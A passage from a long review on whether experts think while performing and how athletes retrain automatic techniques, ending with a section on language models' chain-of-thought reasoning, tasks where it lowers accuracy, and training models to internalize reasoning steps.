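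The four successful interventions do not point to a clear remedy either. In some, people did a second task while performing, which should help by keeping their attention off the movement. In others, people were told to attend to their bodies or to put their performance into words, and according to Masters's theory, both should make them perform worse. Grove and colleagues call the evidence on attention contradictory.

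They also found that most of the studies had not created the conditions in which people would be expected to reinvest. Some lacked pressure, and others used a task that was too simple or that people had not practised enough. Learning with few rules might still protect a practised athlete in an important match, but hardly anyone has tested this on people who learned that way and then practised for years.

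## The case that experts keep thinking while they perform

Some philosophers and psychologists believe that skilled people keep thinking while they perform, that this often helps them, and that they can report some of what they think. They reject the assumption, shared by explicit monitoring theory and Masters's theory, that practice removes conscious thought from a movement, so that thinking about it again can only interfere.

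### Absorbed coping

Those who argue that experts keep thinking while they perform most often attack the view of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. With his brother Stuart, he proposed in the 1980s that people pass through five stages, from following rules as novices to responding directly to the situation as experts. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, calls the state of experts at their best "absorbed coping". He says people in this state do not deliberate, watch what they are doing, or have any sense of themselves as doing it. His examples range from athletes "in the zone" to anyone whose hand takes the shape of the doorknob as they leave a room. He once heard a chess grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position.

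Dreyfus accepts that people deliberate when they are learning or solving a problem, and that they start to attend to their performance when the brain detects something going wrong. Dreyfus and Rousse complain in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (2018) that critics overlook this part of the theory. Stuart Dreyfus says, for example, that a chess master may calculate several moves ahead but judges the resulting positions by intuition. The dispute is therefore mainly about what experts do when things are going well.

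Hubert Dreyfus argues that people do not monitor themselves in the background. If they always did, he reasons, paying attention to what they were doing would not make them perform worse, but it usually does. However, a faint awareness of a movement might be harmless even if close attention to it harms performance, and the experiments in which golfers had to say "stop" tested only close attention.

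His other evidence is how absorption feels, which people can describe only from memory. Dreyfus quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that there is no "I" when he runs after a streetcar, though Sartre admitted that he could not help remembering himself as the one running. Someone who remembers having no thoughts may have had some and forgotten them. The grandmaster may also have played a move he had prepared while his opponent was thinking. *Chess and the conscious mind* argues that players deliberate consciously even when each has one minute for the whole game, which leaves a second and a half per move in a game of 40 moves. Its evidence is two small studies and players' own reports, so the problem with memory applies to this argument too.

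### Thinking on a mountain bike

In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose that thinking and automatic processes work together in almost all skilled action, which they call meshed control. They distinguish three levels. Strategic control sets the overall approach, situation control chooses an action that suits the moment, and implementation control carries it out. Control is mostly automatic at the lowest level, implementation, where the same command to the muscles usually has much the same result. Thinking contributes more at the higher levels, especially when the task is difficult.

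Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011), in *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, describe a cricketer facing a ball at 140 kilometres an hour. The batter has less than half a second to play a shot, yet can aim it through a narrow gap between the fielders, allowing for the bowler and the state of the match. Sutton and colleagues accept that the batter has no time to deliberate and does not do so, but they think that awareness of the match still shapes the stroke. Their view is therefore closer to Dreyfus's than the slogans on either side suggest. On their view, a batter might be able to say where the fielders were but not when the wrists turned.

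Christensen, Bicknell and colleagues give a longer example in *The Sense of Agency and Its Role in Strategic Control*. In October 2014 Kath Bicknell, a mountain biker with more than 15 years' experience, was preparing for a race in Cairns, Australia, on a bike she had never ridden. At a difficult stretch of the trail called Croc's Teeth, she got off and looked for possible routes. She tried to start on the left and cut back towards the middle, but she couldn't make the turn, so she put a foot down and walked back up. After talking to a friend, she aimed for a different point and got through.

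Within about seven metres of trail she had learned that the brakes were powerful, the suspension smooth and the bike stable, and she then rode more aggressively and looked further ahead. In terms of the three levels, her strategy was to ride cautiously until she knew the bike, because a crash could have lost her the race. At the level of the situation, she chose a speed and a line through the obstacle. Implementation included how hard she squeezed the brake levers with her fingers and how she shifted her weight.

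Christensen and colleagues argue that riders are aware of some of the details of how they brake. The effect of squeezing the brakes depends on the slope, the surface, the tyres and the position of the rider's body. Because these keep changing, a fixed habit of squeezing would often slow the bike by the wrong amount. A rider who understands the causes can also work out why something is going wrong, for example that she is too slow to clear a rock because she braked too much at the top. But Christensen and colleagues do not claim that riders are aware of everything they do. Once Bicknell trusted the brakes, she no longer had to think about them, so what she could have reported changed during the ride.

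The example illustrates the theory but does little to test it. Bicknell was one of the researchers and worked from her own field notes. The notes show that she noticed how the bike behaved, but not that noticing it guided her hands. An automatic process might have adjusted to the new brakes anyway. Another of their examples at least links awareness to a decision. After a practice run at the 2013 world championships, Jared Graves raised the pressure in both tyres by one pound per square inch because they had felt unstable on a couple of very fast sections. He must have noticed the instability during the run and remembered it afterwards, but he was reporting on his equipment, not his movements.

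In *Memory systems and the control of skilled action*, Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell argue that most skills never become fully automatic, so declarative knowledge must still contribute substantially. If they are right, experts still use some of the knowledge they can state. Beilock, by contrast, thinks that expert golfers do not use this knowledge during the stroke.

### Montero's argument

The philosopher Barbara Montero, who used to dance ballet, goes further. In her 2016 book *Thought in Action*, she attacks what she calls the just-do-it principle, which holds that experts perform best without thinking when all is going well, and that thinking interferes. Put together with her earlier papers, her argument runs roughly as follows:

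1. Experts try to keep improving even when they are already very good.
2. To improve, they have to notice what they are doing and change it.
3. Performing also requires thought, because experts have to correct mistakes as they happen, may need to try something new to win an important event, and in the arts must avoid dull repetition.
4. People can practise a skill in a way that stops it from becoming so proceduralized that attention disrupts it.
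5. Thinking therefore need not interfere with expert performance, and it often helps.

The first two premises are mostly about practice. A pianist could analyze a passage while practicing and still perform it best without thinking about the fingering. The third premise is about performance, but Dreyfus already accepts that experts think when they need to correct a mistake. The premise counts against his view only when experts think while nothing is wrong, as when a dancer tries to make a familiar phrase look fresh.

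The fourth premise matters most because it explains why the experiments on attention might mislead. If Montero is right, golfers who have practised attending to their stroke should not get worse when they monitor it. The results for the novices whom Beilock and Carr trained in front of a camera fit her prediction, if the camera did make them attend to their stroke.

A performer's state of mind may also change from moment to moment. *What is skilled coping* draws on interviews with a professional string quartet, whose experience of playing ranged from close reflection to trance-like absorption. If performers do shift between these states, Dreyfus and Montero may both be describing real experiences.

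### Golfers who thought aloud

To find out what golfers think about while they putt, Arsal and colleagues had them say their thoughts aloud as they occurred, the method that Ericsson and Simon trusted most. They recruited 52 students, 26 more skilled and 26 less skilled. The more skilled golfers had an average handicap of 4.4, meaning they usually needed four or five strokes more than par for a round. The less skilled golfers had an average handicap of 23.2.

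After practising thinking aloud, each golfer hit 40 putts, half from 101 centimetres and half from 203. They putted twice from each spot before moving to a new one. For half the putts, the researchers added pressure by offering prizes of up to $100 and saying that a golf professional would study the videos. The golfers thought aloud on 32 of the putts and hit the other eight in silence.

The researchers sorted each statement by its purpose. "This is about 6 feet" and "more strength into my swing" counted as strategy, and "elbow inward" counted as mechanics. Other categories included remarks about the previous putt and attempts to get ready, such as "concentrate". The table shows the average number of thoughts per putt.

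| Thoughts | More skilled | Less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| All thoughts about the task | 5.97 | 4.08 |
| On short putts | 5.58 | 3.93 |
| On long putts | 6.37 | 4.24 |
| Strategy only | 1.47 | 0.67 |

The better golfers reported more thoughts. Both groups reported more on longer putts, and the increase was larger among the better golfers. Pressure also increased the number of thoughts, but only on the first putt from each spot. The two groups did not differ significantly in thoughts about mechanics, which averaged fewer than one per putt.

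Arsal and colleagues took these results as evidence against the idea that expert putting is automatic. They argued that if it were automatic, better golfers should report fewer thoughts, and a harder putt should make no difference to them as long as it is within their experience.

The better golfers reported 46 percent more thoughts per putt, but they also took longer, about 22 seconds compared with 18, so they reported only roughly 20 percent more thoughts per second. More than half of their thoughts were about neither strategy nor mechanics, and it is hard to see how a remark such as "now, I will putt" could control a stroke. The less skilled golfers had played for nearly six years, unlike Beilock and Carr's novices, so the comparison cannot overturn the earlier result. Arsal and colleagues add that the experimenter knew which group each golfer was in and could have encouraged the better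 ones to say more.

### Are the laboratory tasks too easy?

Critics of the automaticity experiments say that short putts on a flat surface give experts little to think about, especially after dozens of repetitions. In Arsal and colleagues' experiment, the better golfers' average number of thoughts fell from 6.31 to 5.64 when they putted from the same spot once more. On a real course, golfers face a new putt every time, on grass that slopes and grows in different directions. The champion golfer Jack Nicklaus said he took a long time over putts because he had to concentrate on speed, line and grain.

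A second task may disturb experts so little in the laboratory because the main task is easy. If thinking matters more as a task gets harder, an easy putt leaves plenty of attention for listening to tones. This explanation would be more convincing if a study showed that the same tones disturb experts on a difficult putt. Without an independent measure of difficulty, a supporter of meshed control could dismiss any sign of automaticity by saying the task was too easy.

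The critics also object to the instructions. Golfers do not normally say "stop" at the end of a swing, and batters do not normally judge whether the bat is moving up or down, a task that one group of researchers called "contrived and arbitrary". In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran gave expert golfers a more natural task: correcting a flaw in their own stroke. The golfers holed about as many putts as usual, but their strokes became less consistent. In a second experiment, golfers who only monitored their stroke putted worse.

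Correcting a flaw also requires attention to the movement, so attention alone may not explain the harm. The harm may depend on whether the golfer has a reason to attend. But the first experiment had only 14 golfers and could have missed a small decline. Jackson and colleagues' footballers slowed down even when they had chosen their own goals about movement, so unnatural instructions cannot be the whole explanation either.

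### What reports of planning leave out

A defender of automaticity can accept everything Arsal's golfers said and still deny that they had access to the stroke. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) describes a division of control much like the one Logan and Crump propose for typing, with one system open to awareness and the other automatic. Likewise, a golfer may consciously decide to hit the ball harder without knowing how the arms produce the extra force. The golfers talked from when they picked up the ball until they struck it, and the swing takes up only the last second or so of that time.

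This reply is stronger against some conclusions than others. Beilock has long accepted that experts can attend to their plans without harming their performance. But she and Carr also treated the whole putt, including the preparation, as one practised procedure, and the golfers' thoughts about strategy are evidence against that view. The experiment provides much less evidence about the swing, and Arsal and colleagues themselves distinguish planning a putt from carrying it out.

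Thinking aloud may also have changed the task. The golfers took 22.4 seconds when thinking aloud, compared with 17.9 when silent. They holed about as many putts either way, and an earlier review of many experiments found that thinking aloud does not significantly affect accuracy. But each golfer took only eight silent putts, so a small effect on accuracy would be hard to detect. The extra time could also have prompted thoughts that the golfers would not otherwise have had.

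### What a skilled performer can report

The accounts disagree more about what experts notice while they perform than about what they are aiming for. The table applies each account to Bicknell's ride.

| What she might report | Absorbed coping | Automatic skill | Meshed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: get down without crashing | Yes, afterwards | Yes | Yes, even during the ride |
| Plan: start left, then cut back | Yes, if she had to deliberate | Yes, if she made it beforehand | Yes, including changes on the way |
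| Cue: the brakes are strong | No, she just responds to it | Only if she happened to attend to it | Yes, while it affects her decisions |
| Movement: how she shifted her weight | No | The general technique, but little about this ride | Some of it, if she was adjusting it |

Even Dreyfus accepts that people plan and start actions such as going for a walk. His opponent, the philosopher John McDowell, thinks their knowledge of what they are doing lasts throughout the action. According to a review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, McDowell argues that when the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch was throwing well, he knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out and could have said so if asked, even if he paid no attention to the throw.

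Dreyfus and supporters of meshed control disagree most sharply about cues. *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise* reports his view that statements of fact cannot capture the experience of absorbed coping. If he is right, a rider who says "the brakes are strong" has already left that state. Supporters of meshed control think she can notice the brakes and keep riding well. Bicknell's notes support their view, but she was getting used to a new bike, and Dreyfus would also expect her to pay attention then.

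Montero expects experts to be able to report more about their movements than the other accounts predict, at least if they have practised attending to those movements. Arsal's golfers did occasionally mention mechanics. But a golfer who says "elbow inward" is reporting a thought, and the elbow may not have moved that way. *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (Christensen and Bicknell, 2022) describes such a mistake. Wayne Christensen had ridden mountain bikes for several years but still had a beginner's technique. He understood a technique that Bicknell was teaching him and believed he was using it, until she watched him and saw that he was not. Experts might make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would have to record their movements as well as their words to find out. Toner and Moran already had a device that tracked the putter to a tenth of a millimetre.

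## Retraining an automatic technique by bringing it back under conscious control

Practice can make a faulty technique, like Christensen's on his mountain bike, as automatic as a good one. To correct it, athletes have to attend to steps they can perform without thinking, which tends to disrupt the skill. They then have to perform the new version in competition, where pressure may bring back the old one.

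The golfer Craig Perks had tried for about nine years to flatten his left wrist during the swing. After he won the Players Championship in 2002, a new coach got him to do it within two swings. But Perks couldn't stop thinking about mechanics when he played. His earnings fell, and he retired from professional golf after the 2007 season. "I was playing golf swing instead of golf," he said. Carson and Collins (2014), in *Effective skill refinement*, argue that a new technique must change the movement itself, hold up under pressure, and last for months or years, and Perks's met only the first of these requirements.

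Carson and Collins (2011), in *Refining and regaining skills in fixation/diversification stage performers*, distinguish between refining a technique (adopting a version new to the athlete) and regaining one the athlete used to have. Ski jumpers refined their technique when they began to hold their skis in a V. The golfer Luke Donald had to regain his after a wrist injury. Regaining a technique takes less learning, but in both cases the athlete may keep reverting to the current version. Experienced cyclists who pedal to a metronome, for example, drift back to their own rhythm when it stops.

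### Five stages

In 2011, Howie Carson and Dave Collins, who work in sport psychology and coaching, proposed a procedure for both kinds of change, called the Five-A Model after the initials of its stages. The table combines their original proposal with practical advice from their 2016 paper, *Implementing the Five-A Model of technical refinement*, and with measures they used on golfers.

| Stage | What the athlete attends to | What people say | What they measure |
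|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Nothing new, so that the usual technique shows | Athlete and coach discuss whether to change anything, and what | The current movement, on video or in three dimensions |
| Awareness | The one part that has to change | The athlete says how the old and new versions felt | Mental effort, which should rise |
| Adjustment | The feel of the new version | The coach confirms which attempts were right | The position of that part, which should approach the target |
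| (Re)Automation | The rhythm of the whole movement | A single word, such as "swish" | Mental effort, which should fall |
| Assurance | A rehearsed routine, not the part that changed | Coach and researchers show the athlete the results | Whether the new movement survives fatigue, pressure and time |

The Analysis stage matters because the technique may not be the problem. The golfer Bernhard Langer repeatedly suffered from the "yips", which spoil putting. The cause could have been anxiety, which calls for psychological help, or dystonia, a disorder of muscle control. A new putting stroke might not have cured either.

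In the Awareness stage, athletes do contrast drills, in which they alternate between the old and new versions of a technique. This makes them deliberately produce a fault they normally commit without noticing. An Olympic weightlifter began by holding a broomstick in the position that had injured him, then moved it into a safer one. Golfers hit balls into a net so that they can't judge a swing by where the ball goes. Carson and Collins warn that performance will drop at this stage, and that once a movement is no longer automatic, going back to the old version is almost as hard as finishing the change.

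During Adjustment, the athlete performs the old version less and less often, and watches video of their own best attempts while imagining how the movement feels. In (Re)Automation, they replace thoughts about the changed part with a cue for the whole movement, because a cue for one part could keep the movement split into parts. For example, one javelin thrower listened to a recording of bleeps timed to match his footfalls. The whole process can take up to a year.

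The procedure gives athletes the kind of rules that Masters thinks people "reinvest" under pressure, meaning they use the rules to consciously control their movements. The assurance stage is meant to prevent this by having athletes perform when they are tired or being judged by others. No one has compared athletes who went through this stage with athletes who skipped it.

### Telling from the swing whether a golfer is thinking about it

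Asking athletes how hard they are concentrating may make them concentrate, so Carson and Collins look for signs of conscious control in the movement. They have a golfer hit ten shots, measure the position of one part of the body at the same point in each swing, and calculate the standard deviation of those positions. If the golfer is consciously controlling the left elbow, its position should vary less from swing to swing, while the positions of unrelated parts of the body should vary slightly more. When the movement becomes automatic again, the variation in both should return to normal.

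Carson and Collins expect greater consistency only in the part of the movement that the golfer is controlling. Toner and Moran's finding that golfers putted less consistently while correcting a flaw would fit this prediction if the inconsistency came from other parts of the stroke.

### Three golfers

In *Tracking technical refinement in elite performers*, Carson and Collins (2015) followed three golfers, whom they called John, Chris and Peter. John was a 42-year-old club professional, Chris a 27-year-old tournament professional, and Peter a 25-year-old amateur with a handicap of zero. Each wore a motion-capture suit one to three times a week and rated his mental effort on a scale from 0 to 150.

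| Golfer | Intended change | Movement | Mental effort | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Left elbow pointing down in the backswing | Distance from elbow to breastbone fell from 20.2 to 14.9 cm | Average fell from 128 to 38 | None |
| Chris | A different path for the downswing | Distance from left hand to right elbow rose from 32 to about 41 cm | Rose to 138, then fell to 10 | New technique still there after 28 and 77 days |
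| Peter | Hips driving towards the target | Shifted about 5 cm, then went back | Rose about sevenfold | Old technique after 31 and 87 days |

John had designed his change himself and had already started it, so nobody recorded his original swing. He moved his elbow as he intended, but he didn't follow the practice schedule. Once the elbow was right, he started correcting other things he thought were wrong. Carson and Collins think this is why signs of conscious control returned.

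Chris had worked with several coaches over five years without lasting success. He went through all five stages in about six months, but his progress was uneven. During the Awareness stage, the position of his hand differed by as much as 30 centimetres between sessions. In the final stage, he hit shots after riding an exercise bike and after short sprints. The exercise raised his heart rate, as anxiety would, but nobody was judging him or offering a prize. Carson and Collins accept that they did not test resistance to pressure in any depth.

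Peter never got past the Awareness stage. His coach had chosen the change, and Peter was not convinced he needed it. He kept switching his attention between different parts of the swing, and he, his coach and the researchers agreed to stop before the competitive season.

Chris's results show that an accomplished golfer can change an automatic swing and keep the change for at least 11 weeks. They do not show that the five stages were responsible, because he also had more attention, better equipment and a more detailed plan than before. Carson and Collins say the method failed with John because he did not follow the plan, and with Peter because he did not believe in it. That may be true, but these failures don't test the model very well, because any failure could be put down to poor commitment.

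The evidence for variability as a sign of conscious control is weaker still. For Chris, variation in the target position rose by about a fifth in the Awareness stage, when it should have fallen. It was lowest during Adjustment, returned to its original level during (Re)Automation, and was well above that level by the follow-up. Carson and Collins take the later increase to mean that he was thinking about the swing less, but a swing that had become less consistent would show the same increase. They also chose the unrelated body part for comparison only after several sessions. A motion-capture suit records so many positions that variation in one of them is likely, by chance, to rise and fall as predicted. Carson's thesis, *Working inside the black box*, reports that a later check on six performers confirmed the measures. It would be more convincing if researchers named both body parts before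 the athlete started.

### Old Way/New Way

Yuri Hanin and colleagues, who worked with Olympic athletes in Finland, used contrast drills to change techniques much faster. Their method, Old Way/New Way, came from work on children's spelling mistakes. The idea is that an old habit interferes with a new one until the learner can clearly tell them apart.

One of their athletes was a swimmer with a faulty starting dive. He first concentrated on how the old dive felt, then on how the new one felt. Next he alternated between them, and everyone involved called each attempt the "old way" or the "new way". Finally he practised the new dive with variations, such as looking in a different direction or gliding further. The retraining took 90 minutes. Three days later, at the national championships, 85 percent of his starts were correct, and eight months later 94 percent were.

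Hanin's team counted a start as correct if it was fast. Carson and Collins object that the published results include no information about the dive itself, and that a swimmer at a national championship might start faster for other reasons. In *Modifying Technique in Self-Paced Motor Tasks*, Vecchione, Madill and Hodges (2021) find the results more persuasive. They point out that Hanin's team also treated a javelin thrower and a sprinter, and that all three athletes used the desired technique more than 80 percent of the time after a single session.

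If one session is enough, most of the Five-A Model is unnecessary. But some faults may have been harder to correct than others, and Chris's swings show how misleading a measurement on a single day can be. Hanin's team also used a later version of their method in more than a dozen events, from pole vault to pistol shooting, but unlike Carson and Collins, who published Peter's case, they published only a few of their cases, so nobody outside the team can tell how the others turned out.

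The longest follow-up comes from a javelin thrower who had lost his technique after an injury. Collins et al. (1999), in *Getting it back*, had him alternate between correct and incorrect throws, and between right-handed and left-handed ones. He still had the recovered technique at least two years later and was throwing as far as he had four years before the treatment. His case is not an independent test of the Five-A Model, because Carson and Collins used it to design the model.

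### What players and coaches say goes wrong

Technical changes seem to be common among professional golfers. In a 2013 study by Carson, Collins and Áine MacNamara, European Tour players and their coaches described almost continuous work to stop old faults from returning. Even players who considered a change successful often said it later failed in competition.

In *The prevalence and influence of psychosocial factors on technical refinement*, Toner, Carson and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight tennis players who had competed nationally and had tried to change a stroke. Because they recruited only players who had tried this, the interviews can't show how common such attempts are. The players had spent between one and four years on the change. Four called the result a success. None of the other four thought they had become worse players overall, but three said the improvement had come too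 late.

Players had the most trouble in matches. One player had hit the new forehand well in practice the day before a tournament, but went back to the old one in his first match because he was losing to someone he had expected to beat. Another tried to avoid hitting topspin forehands, and when he had to hit one he kept adjusting his grip. Several thought they had started using the new stroke in tournaments too soon. Players who succeeded remembered coaches telling them that mistakes were acceptable and that the change would take months.

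These interviews took place up to five years after the events, and people can unknowingly revise their memories to fit how things turned out. For example, players whose forehands improved may remember being more patient than they were.

Kearney, Carson and Collins (2018), in *Implementing technical refinement in high-level athletics*, interviewed six coaches of jumpers and javelin throwers. All six began by making the athlete more aware of the movement, and five worked in stages, although none had learned to do this from formal training. This is some evidence that the general approach makes sense to people who don't know the model. But only two deliberately disrupted the old movement. *A dive into the application of changing technique with sport practitioners*, based on interviews with 15 coaches and therapists, also found little sign that they had athletes practise errors or alternate between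 old and new versions of a movement. The therapists worried about safety, and the coaches thought it would be counterproductive.

### Changing a technique without describing it

Vecchione and colleagues found only four studies of technical change that had more than 30 athletes, compared groups, and retested people later. None examined the Five-A Model or Old Way/New Way.

Three of the four studies tested a method in which athletes exaggerate their error, then try again without it, but are never told the correct movement. Adolescents who practised the standing long jump this way jumped further a week later than those who had received ordinary instruction. Coaches saw fewer technical errors in experienced golfers and weightlifters who used the method, but most of the physical measurements showed no significant advantage. So drawing athletes' attention to a fault may help even if nobody describes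 the correct technique.

In the remaining study, Gray, who had earlier studied what batters notice under pressure, tried to get baseball players to hit the ball higher and faster without telling them how to move. In a batting simulator, one group had to hit balls over a virtual barrier, which he moved according to how well they were doing. Two other groups received instructions, one about the body and the other about the bat. After six sessions, the barrier group had improved more than the other two, and it was still hitting the ball at a better angle a month later.

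The comparison was not quite fair, because only the barrier group's practice adapted to each player. Gray also mainly measured the ball's flight, which shows little about how the batters moved, and he did not test the batters in competition. Even so, the result counts against the view that athletes have to think about a technique to change it. Carson and Collins had written in 2016 that only changing the task would probably not produce results that lasted or held up under pressure, though they admitted that nobody had tested this.

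Carson and Collins based their doubts partly on a study of netball players who practised shooting at a raised ring while counting tones, which kept their minds off the movement. The researchers wanted the players to shoot in a higher arc, but the arc eventually became lower. Carson and Collins conclude that change seems to require conscious attention. But the players' shots did change without the players noticing, so the study shows that a technique can change without awareness, though not necessarily in the direction the coach wants.

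A constraint works best when the new movement produces better results than the old one, as higher hits do with the barrier in place. It may be less useful for an athlete who has to give up a movement that causes injuries but still produces good results.

### Is the new description a recovered memory?

By the end of the Awareness stage, an athlete can often describe part of a movement they previously performed without thinking. Carson and Collins compare this to unlocking a black box. They think concentrating on a part of the movement gives the athlete access to the memory that controls it. If they are right, retraining would restore the athlete's ability to put into words knowledge that had become automatic with practice.

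But the athletes had other sources of information. Chris watched video of his old and new swings while he practised, and the researchers measured his movements in three dimensions. A friend who had seen the same material could probably have described his fault equally well. Much of his description may therefore have been new declarative knowledge, learned much as a coach would learn about his swing.

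Athletes can also learn from contrast drills without video, because the two versions of a movement feel different. They may be constructing their reports, like the typists who typed the letters before judging where the keys were. These reports can be useful even if they reveal nothing about how the brain had been controlling the movement.

The javelin thrower regained a way of throwing, but this does not show that he regained an ability to describe it. Regaining a technique looks more like a case of recovered memory because the athlete once performed the movement. But this thrower may never have been able to describe his best throws, and the researchers used three-dimensional analysis to work out what he needed to change.

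To find out where athletes' descriptions of their technique come from, researchers could ask for the descriptions before the athletes see any video, and check them against motion capture. Some athletes could then do contrast drills without video or comments from a coach, while others only watch footage of themselves. If the drills alone made the descriptions more accurate, this would show that athletes can learn about a movement by feeling it. To show that the athletes had remembered something they once knew, researchers would also need a record of what they could say as beginners.

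It would be just as useful to question them again after the new technique had become automatic. Carson and Collins measured how hard Chris was concentrating at the follow-up sessions but did not report whether he could still describe what he had changed.

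## When language models stop writing out their reasoning

Researchers rarely have a record of what a skilled person could say as a beginner. They can have one for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, because engineers can save the text it learned from. Some models also go through a change that looks like proceduralization. At first they write out the steps of a problem, but after more training they give only the answer.

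A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. To choose each token, it passes everything written so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation. The layers' results, called hidden states, are long lists of numbers. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Given 12 × 34, for example, it might write "12 × 4 = 48" and "12 × 30 = 360", then add them to get 408.

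Once the model has written 48, that number becomes part of the input for every later token, much as a person might use a figure jotted on paper. A step computed inside the network without being written out exists only in the hidden states, which people cannot read directly. Chain of thought therefore lets the model store intermediate results where people can read them, though the written steps may not accurately show how the model got its answer.

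In 2022, researchers showed that asking models to write out their steps improved their answers to problems in arithmetic, common sense and symbolic reasoning. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train its o1 models to write long chains of thought before answering. According to *Exstill* (2026), all the leading models now reason before answering, and users can often choose how much.

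### Tasks where reasoning makes the answers worse

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without chain of thought on six tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. On three of the tasks, models performed much worse with chain of thought.

The first task gave the model 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules about which letters can come next, then asked whether a new string followed the same rules. People can learn to do this without being able to state the rules. The second task was to match a computer-generated face to the picture of the same person in a set of five. The third was to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback, until the model got all ten right or had gone through the list 15 times. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten vehicles, but each vehicle had a unique licence plate, so memorising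 which plate belonged to which group would sort all ten correctly.

The table shows each model's result without chain of thought, then with it. Guessing would score 50 percent on the strings and 20 percent on the faces.

| Model | Letter strings | Faces | Rounds to learn the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5%, then 64.4% | 64.0%, then 51.2% | 2.9, then 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7%, then 62.7% | 44.0%, then 29.6% | 2.4, then 5.5 |
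| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9%, then 67.7% | 97.8%, then 94.8% | 2.3, then 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0%, then 62.0% | 66.0%, then 54.6% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9%, then 57.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

Three other Llama models lost about two points on the strings. Two more vision models lost two or three points on the faces, but they were already scoring below chance, because weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

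The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36 points on the letter strings, comes from comparing two different models. They could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared its 57.7 percent accuracy with the 94.0 percent that GPT-4o scored without written reasoning on the same 440 problems. GPT-4o's own accuracy fell 23 points when it wrote out its reasoning, which is better evidence that reasoning caused the drop.

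The result for faces resembles verbal overshadowing in people, but the models had all the pictures available throughout, so describing a face could not have damaged a memory of it. The researchers also generated all the faces in each problem from one description, with the same hair and eye colour, so listing those features could not single anyone out. Scores still fell when they dropped this restriction. This may be because the model relies less on the picture as the text gets longer. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that models answer questions about images more accurately when they give more weight to the relevant part of the image, and cites evidence that long reasoning reduces the weight they give to images.

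The vehicles show most clearly what went wrong. With chain of thought, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score the tempting but imperfect rule would produce. When the researchers told the models to match licence plates, chain of thought did as well as answering directly. The models could reason their way to the right method, but by default they reasoned towards a general rule.

### Why the other three tasks were different

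In logic tests, people get worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first have to explain how both could be true. Chain of thought instead raised GPT-4o's score on one set of these problems from 53 to 94 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that the people had no training in logic, while models learn from text that contains a lot of logic. But on the problems taken from existing datasets, chain of thought lowered the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had done best without it, by about four to eight points.

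Another task is to judge how far a glass can tilt before the water reaches the rim. People do better if they imagine tilting it than if they reason in words. Models have no experience of handling glasses, so they have no better method that reasoning in words could replace, and chain of thought made no significant difference to their performance.

The last task was choosing the best of four apartments. People saw 48 facts about the apartments for four seconds each, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who did something else. A model can reread every fact, so chain of thought mostly helped. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 81 to 95 percent. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 43 to 20 percent, though often because it gave no answer.

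These explanations are plausible, but it would be easy to explain any mismatch in results by pointing to some difference between people and models. Liu and colleagues also accept that adapting the tasks for models may have removed the effect.

The researchers compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought, to check whether psychology had helped them find cases where chain of thought hurts performance. None of 100,000 random samples from the earlier results showed such a large average drop. The 50 results come from only six tasks, so this test probably overstates the certainty, but using psychology to choose tasks does seem to work better than choosing at random.

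### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the six tasks on 2026 models. On other tasks, written reasoning still sometimes makes models do worse. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving the individual characters in a text. Given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2 percent right with its reasoning mode off and 88.6 percent with it on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of using software tools under constraints, most models did better with reasoning on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, Claude without reasoning adjusted a failed search and found the information, but with reasoning it changed several settings at once and never found a combination that worked.

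A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues cut off models' reasoning after each line and made them answer there. On one set of questions about images, the model MM-Eureka scored 75.8 percent without reasoning and 76.4 percent with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 86.0 percent if it had always stopped at the first right answer.

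Nobody could stop a model at the right answer without already knowing that answer, and a model that answers after each of about 20 lines will sometimes be right by luck. But luck cannot explain the whole effect, because models abandoned right answers on 24 percent of questions that required an answer of their own, compared with 11 percent of multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are easier.

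The result for letter strings might mean that written reasoning weakens whatever models pick up from statistical patterns. If so, it should also weaken stereotypes, such as pairing men's names with careers. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. Reasoning also did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, which counts against this explanation. It may instead activate some models' training against stereotypes.

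### Removing the steps a few at a time

Written reasoning is slow and costs money, so engineers have looked for ways to keep its benefits without the text. They call the result internalized reasoning, which means that after further training, a model carries out inside the network the steps it once wrote out.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write every step. They then deleted the steps, starting with the first, and trained the model again after each deletion. Their example is 12 × 34. They write every number backwards because digits are easier to predict in the order people carry. The partial products, 48 and 360, become 8 4 and 0 6 3, and the answer, 408, becomes 8 0 4.

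| Stage | Text between the question and the answer | Answer |
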